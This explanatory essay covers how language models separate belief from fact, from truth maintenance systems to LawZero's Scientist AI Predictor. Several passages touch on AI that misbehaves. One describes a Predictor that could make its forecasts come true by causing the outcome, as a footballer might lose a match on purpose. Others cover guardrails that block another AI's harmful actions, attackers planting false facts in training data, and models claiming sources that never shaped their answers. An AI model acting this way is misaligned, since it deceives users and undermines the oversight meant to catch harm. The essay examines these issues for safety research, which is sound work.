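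Open-weight models still have difficulty with false beliefs, but how much depends on the wording. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested ten of these models in August 2026 with 18 expressions in place of "I believe". For "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 percentage points higher when the claim was true than when it was false. For "I believe", the gap was 28 points. For "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. The five largest models did well when users said they were 0% to 80% confident. When users said they were 100% confident, the models' accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points.

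Nguyen and Salim argue that the models fail because they misread the task, checking whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the responses mainly checked the facts. When the claim was false, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. That gap could have come from which questions happened to prompt fact-checking, so the researchers also changed the instructions. On expressions such as "I believe" and "I think", forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, and requiring it lowered accuracy to 37%. The models evidently could separate what the user believes from what is true, but did not do so unprompted.

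They also reduced each model's attention to the claim, meaning the weight it gave to that part of the text, while it produced the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the belief question rose from 59% to 71% for false claims, while accuracy on whether the same claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The change had little or no consistent effect in the other nine models.

Interpreting a user's "I believe" is a different ability from self-assessment. A model could correctly interpret every sentence about belief and knowledge, including the rule that only truths can be known, and still write "I know" before a fact it invented. A program that always answers "yes" would also get full marks on the belief question, so Nguyen and Salim checked their attention experiment against a question whose right answer was sometimes "no".

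## Recording the source of each claim: from truth maintenance to the Scientist AI

A language model can write "I know this from a 2019 review" even if no such review had any effect on its answer. Some programs of the 1970s could explain their conclusions reliably because they stored the reasons for each one as they drew it. Doyle described the best-known design in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) and published a fuller version in 1979.

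### A program that keeps its reasons

A truth maintenance system works alongside another program that does the reasoning. Whenever that program draws a conclusion, it gives the system a justification, which lists the beliefs the conclusion depends on. The system marks a belief IN if it has a valid justification and OUT if it doesn't. A justification can also require another belief to be OUT, so an assumption can stay IN until there is a reason to reject it.

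Suppose the clinic used such a program and it held three beliefs about a patient:

1. The scanner is working properly, because nobody has reported a fault.
2. The cloudy area in the image is in the patient's lung, because of belief 1.
3. The patient has the disease, because of belief 2.

All three beliefs are IN. A technician then reports dirt on the detector. Belief 1 loses its only justification and goes OUT, which takes belief 2 OUT, and then belief 3. The program no longer has a reason to believe that the patient is ill, but it has not concluded that the patient is healthy. If a biopsy had also found the disease, belief 3 would have had a second justification and would have stayed IN.

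Beliefs can justify each other in a circle. Suppose the program had also inferred belief 2 from belief 3, because diseased patients usually have cloudy lungs. After the technician's report, each belief would still have the other as a justification. *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* lists the steps that prevent such a circle from keeping beliefs IN. The system suspends the status of all the affected beliefs, then marks each one IN only if it finds support that does not lead back to that belief.

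If a biopsy contradicts belief 3, the program can also trace the stored justifications back to the assumption about the scanner and withdraw that assumption, without trying out every other belief it holds. In a later summary, Doyle described the general idea as keeping track of "what information has been computed from what".

Such a program would have handled patient C well. If it had used a rule that this framing means disease, it would have recorded the framing in its justification for C's diagnosis. If someone had then removed the rule, the program would have withdrawn every diagnosis that depended on it alone. But each belief was either IN or OUT, with no degrees in between, and people had to write the rules. Nobody could write good rules for recognising diseased tissue from pixels, so the field turned to programs that learn.

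### How training loses the record

Each training step changes many weights slightly, and later steps change them again. After training, no part of the network corresponds to a particular scan or report. If a report turns out to be wrong, there is nothing to mark OUT, and attribution methods can only estimate which answers it affected.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) describes what this means for language models. People who say that a meeting is at 3 PM imply that they are in a position to know, but a model can produce the same sentence without access to the calendar. The paper argues that training on human feedback makes such assertions systematic, because it rewards models for satisfying users and not for having a justification.

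In 2024 Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues tried to restore part of the record of sources with a method called source-aware training. They attached an identifier to each training document so that the model would learn it with the content, then trained the model to give the identifier along with its answer. On a collection of invented biographies, a small model learned to cite the right documents without becoming much worse at predicting text, provided the training data presented the facts in varied forms.

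A correct citation is useful because a reader can look it up. But the model predicts the identifier the same way it predicts any other text, so a correct identifier doesn't prove that the answer came from that document. Deleting the document from the archive would leave the answer unchanged. The cited document may also be wrong.

### Sorting the training data

The Scientist AI is a proposal for using information about sources from the start of training. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the Scientist AI's main component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context from a user and returns the probability that the statement is true. The main aim is safety, since Bengio wants a system that understands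 the world without having goals of its own, but the proposal is also directly relevant to the difference between belief and knowledge.

Before training, a process called contextualisation turns all the raw data into two kinds of record:

- A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement.
- A communication act records that a particular source said something, with the place and date.

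The second kind is useful because even when a claim is false, it is true that somebody made it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy. The Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. Contextualisation also works for text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because it is true that somebody said it. If it is unclear which kind a statement is, it is treated as the second.

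Whether the claim is true becomes a latent variable, which the data do not contain and the Predictor has to infer. Users can then ask about the claim in the form used only for facts in the training data. An ordinary language model, whose probabilities are about text, has no such form.

The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, starting with a prior that favours causal models of the world with shorter descriptions. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that is zero only when the Predictor matches this posterior. They specify what the sorting and the loss must achieve, but don't give a finished algorithm for either.

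### An Earth that accelerates upwards

One example in the paper is the Flat Earth Society's claim that things fall because the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards at 9.8 m/s². The claim would go through the system as follows.

1. Contextualisation records that the society's FAQ page stated this in 2025.
2. A component called the Explainer proposes latent statements that might account for the record. It has to include the claim itself. It might also propose that the society's members repeat the claim regardless of the evidence.
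3. The Predictor gives each of these statements a probability. Training adjusts the probabilities so that together they explain all the records as well as possible.
4. A user asks whether the Earth is accelerating upwards, in the form reserved for facts, and gets a probability.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the claim starts at 50% and the society would publish it with a probability of 90% whether or not it was true. By Bayes' rule, the record that the society published it leaves the claim at 50%. A thousand websites that copy the page don't change this either, if they would have copied it anyway. Measurements of gravity do, because gravity is slightly weaker at the equator than at the poles, but would be the same everywhere on a flat Earth that accelerated as a whole. If the measurements are 10,000 times as probable when the claim is false as when it is true, the claim's probability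 falls to about 0.01%. An ordinary language model trained on the same thousand websites would have become more likely to repeat the claim.

Measurements settle this case, but we lack them for most questions people care about. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that for topics such as psychology or history there are usually only communication acts, which often contradict each other.

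Reports alone can leave a question open even when they all agree. Suppose three doctors independently write that a certain pattern in the lung is harmless. If it is harmless and each doctor is right 90% of the time, all three would say so with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. If it is dangerous and each doctor is right only 10% of the time, the probability is also 0.729. The second explanation sounds absurd only because we already believe that doctors are usually right. Measurements can support that belief. If biopsies have confirmed 90 of 100 other claims by these doctors, the second explanation is no longer credible, as long as the doctors are about as reliable on this question as on the ones the biopsies checked.

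Bengio and colleagues rely on this kind of connection. They expect a single fact about the world will often explain what many sources say, and so will give a shorter overall description than explaining each source separately. They list this as an assumption that needs testing.

Contextualisation could help when radiologists always misread a certain pattern in the same way, an error that a search for neighbours can't reveal. A contextualised training set would record only that a radiologist called the scan diseased. A few biopsies of patients with that pattern could then reveal the mistake, and the Predictor could discount the other labels. Without biopsies, the Predictor couldn't discover the error.

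### What the paper proves

The main result about accuracy concerns unjustified confidence. The Predictor fails in this sense when it gives a statement a probability above 0.95 but the exact posterior is below 0.90, or when it makes the corresponding error near zero. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough training, the share of users' questions that produce such failures approaches zero. Their proof relies on the fact that every failure involves a gap of more than 0.05 between the Predictor and the posterior, and they assume that such gaps become vanishingly rare. It is hard to determine whether a real network would satisfy this assumption.

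The result also concerns only the share of failures. Questions about scans like patient B's are rare, so the Predictor could be overconfident about all of them without changing that share much. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it may remain overconfident on rare questions.

The safety theorem is about hidden goals. In the system they analyse, a guardrail estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of some specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm above a set limit. The theorem groups all possible Predictors by their training loss and states that

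probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss group before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

The proof only has to average over the groups, so the result depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and is trying to predict how the team will do at the World Cup. The player can make an accurate prediction by forecasting a defeat and then losing on purpose. Training that doesn't reward such effects creates no incentive for the Predictor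 to learn this strategy.

They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the guardrail of a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

But errors in neural networks are often far from independent. A network that relies on framing misclassifies every healthy patient from C's ward for the same reason. Similarly, a guardrail that wrongly learned that slow persuasion is harmless could make all 10,000 errors because of that one mistake. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They also concede that dangerous Predictors may be much less rare if the harmful errors match the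 ways Predictors commonly differ. They can't calculate C or R for a real system, and they note that a search for dangerous Predictors could show that R is large but not that it is small.

For the four patients, the theorem matters less than the accuracy argument. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, such as a confident wrong diagnosis of patient B. It also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so it gives no protection when that estimate misses a hazard.

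The paper reports no experiments. LawZero's research page describes one, which found that existing language models often notice noise in their internal activity, but this has little to do with the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests of their assumptions, such as comparing the Predictor's answers to "X" and "somebody wrote X", or checking that its answers stay the same when the question is paraphrased or translated. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components.

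### Getting from a probability to its grounds

The Predictor outputs a probability, as a classifier does, and a 0.98 from it can be just as hard to interpret. The training records include their sources, but the Predictor doesn't look anything up in the records when it answers. They affected its weights as any other training data would.

However, a doctor could also ask the Predictor whether more than 95% of patients with scans like this one have the disease. Under the beliefs from the section on evidence, the answer would be above 0.999 for patient A. For patient B, it would be 0.05 if the belief about the rate is flat. The answers to several such questions would describe a second-order distribution. Single labels still can't reward truthful reports of ignorance, so this works only if the Predictor has come close to a posterior with a sensible prior.

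Bengio also wants the system to estimate how far it can trust its own answers. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) proposed asking whether the posterior probability of an event lies in some interval, such as 0.90 to 0.95. The question has a definite answer even when the event is uncertain, because the prior and the data determine the posterior.

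Such an interval measures how precisely the network has computed the posterior, not how much evidence there is. With unlimited computing power, the interval would shrink to a single point for every question. That point might be 0.50 for patient B, with no cases behind it, and would also be 0.50 for a patient whose scan resembles thousands of earlier ones, half of them from diseased patients. A doctor who took a narrow interval to mean strong evidence would make the same mistake as one who took a high score that way.

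The Explainer comes closer to supplying grounds. Suppose it proposes for patient A that the lung tissue in the scan is clouded. The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.98. It gives the disease 0.99 if the tissue is clouded and 0.49 if it isn't. The answer is the average:

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.49 = 0.98

The system can show these numbers together with the answer. They indicate that the diagnosis depends on the clouding.

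The Explainer could propose the same statement for patient C, whose lung is clouded too. If the Predictor relies on the framing, it gives the disease 0.98 whether or not the tissue is clouded, and the average is again 0.98. These numbers are consistent, so a training penalty for inconsistency would not catch the problem. But a doctor who looked at them would see that the clouding made no difference to the answer. When a language model simply writes that it based a diagnosis on clouded tissue, the doctor has no such numbers.

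The doctor would still not know what the answer did depend on, unless the Explainer also proposed a statement about the framing. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the Predictor judges whatever it proposes. This check protects against bad arguments, but the Predictor can't judge a statement the Explainer leaves out. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network may contain information that never appears in its stated reasons. The Predictor can also answer in a single pass without the Explainer, in which case it gives no reasons.

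Even a complete explanation would contain less than a truth maintenance system stores, because it lists statements and their probabilities but not the training records that made them probable. If the hospital discovers that a radiologist invented some reports, it can add this to the context of a question, and a good Predictor would then discount the reports without retraining. But the hospital would have to ask about each patient again, whereas a truth maintenance system would withdraw the affected diagnoses automatically.

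This doesn't work for a record that entered the data as a fact. The exact posterior gives such a record a probability of 1. A question that assumes the record is false therefore has no defined answer, because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The hospital would need to correct the data and retrain the Predictor.

### Who certifies the facts

Entering a false claim as a fact is therefore a much worse mistake than entering a true claim as a communication act. No amount of later evidence can overturn the false fact, whereas the other mistake only deprives the Predictor of some evidence. This is a good reason to treat doubtful cases as communication acts, as the design does.

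After Bengio's talk, an audience member asked what would stop an attacker from planting false facts online. Bengio replied that text from a website would be recorded as a claim the website published on a certain date, and that the factual form would be used only for data known to be true. For the errors that remain, Bengio and colleagues recommend data quality checks and more frequent abstention. Their analysis does not cover deliberate manipulation of the data selection.

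LawZero's examples show how hard it is to separate facts from communication acts. By the paper's definition, only measurements, program outputs and proofs are facts, and in the talk Bengio counted even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. Yet the paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a fact, and *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are true, but scientists concluded them from many observations. If such conclusions can count as facts, somebody has to decide which ones are certain enough. The clinic would face the same decision with biopsies, since a biopsy result is partly a measurement and partly a pathologist's opinion.

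A strict rule avoids most of these decisions, but leaves few facts to learn from on many topics. The Predictor would then get little direct training on the factual form, and "X is true" might gradually come to mean something else, such as "most experts would say X". Bengio named this kind of drift when asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. He has arguments that it shouldn't happen, and requiring the Explainer to consider whether each claim is true is meant to help, but he could not rule it out. He suggested testing whether the Predictor interprets statements as an ordinary language model does. Such a test would probably catch a large change in meaning, but it might miss a drift from truth towards expert opinion, because ordinary language models also learned from what people write.

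### A poor prior and a rough approximation

The Predictor can also be wrong because it approximates the posterior poorly, or because the posterior itself is wrong. For the first problem, Bengio and colleagues propose using safety margins and abstaining whenever the approximation is uncertain. This seems sensible, but it requires a good estimate of the approximation error, and they leave measuring that error to future work.

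Margins do not help with the second problem. With the two candidate networks from the section on Bayesian learning, the exact posterior gave patient B 0.50 or 0.97, depending on the prior. A Predictor that matched the 0.97 would have no approximation error. The proposed remedy is a broad prior, which allows any causal model that one can write down and favours the simpler ones. It may well be true for gravity that such a prior is unlikely to be badly wrong once there is enough informative data. For a kind of scan that nobody has seen before, the answer still depends mostly on the prior, and Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information about a given hazard.

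### Cost and timing

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics doubt the Scientist AI would be as technically solid in practice as in theory. They also point out that leading AI systems are improving very quickly and are very expensive to match, so the Scientist AI may come too late.

Bengio answers that the Scientist AI need not cost more than current models because it can use the same raw data, types of network and training tools. He also says that LawZero can build it in stages. The first stage would be a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's planned action is harmful and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The guardrail only has to make predictions, so it could be useful before anyone has built a complete agent on the same principles.

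The paper weakens the point about cost. It says the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, presumably because such a model has already learned to imitate people. A developer would therefore have to contextualise an enormous amount of text and train a large network from scratch. But Bengio and colleagues also suggest a much cheaper experiment, fine-tuning an existing model on contextualised data, which could show whether distinguishing facts from reports makes answers more accurate. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started with $40 million from donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.
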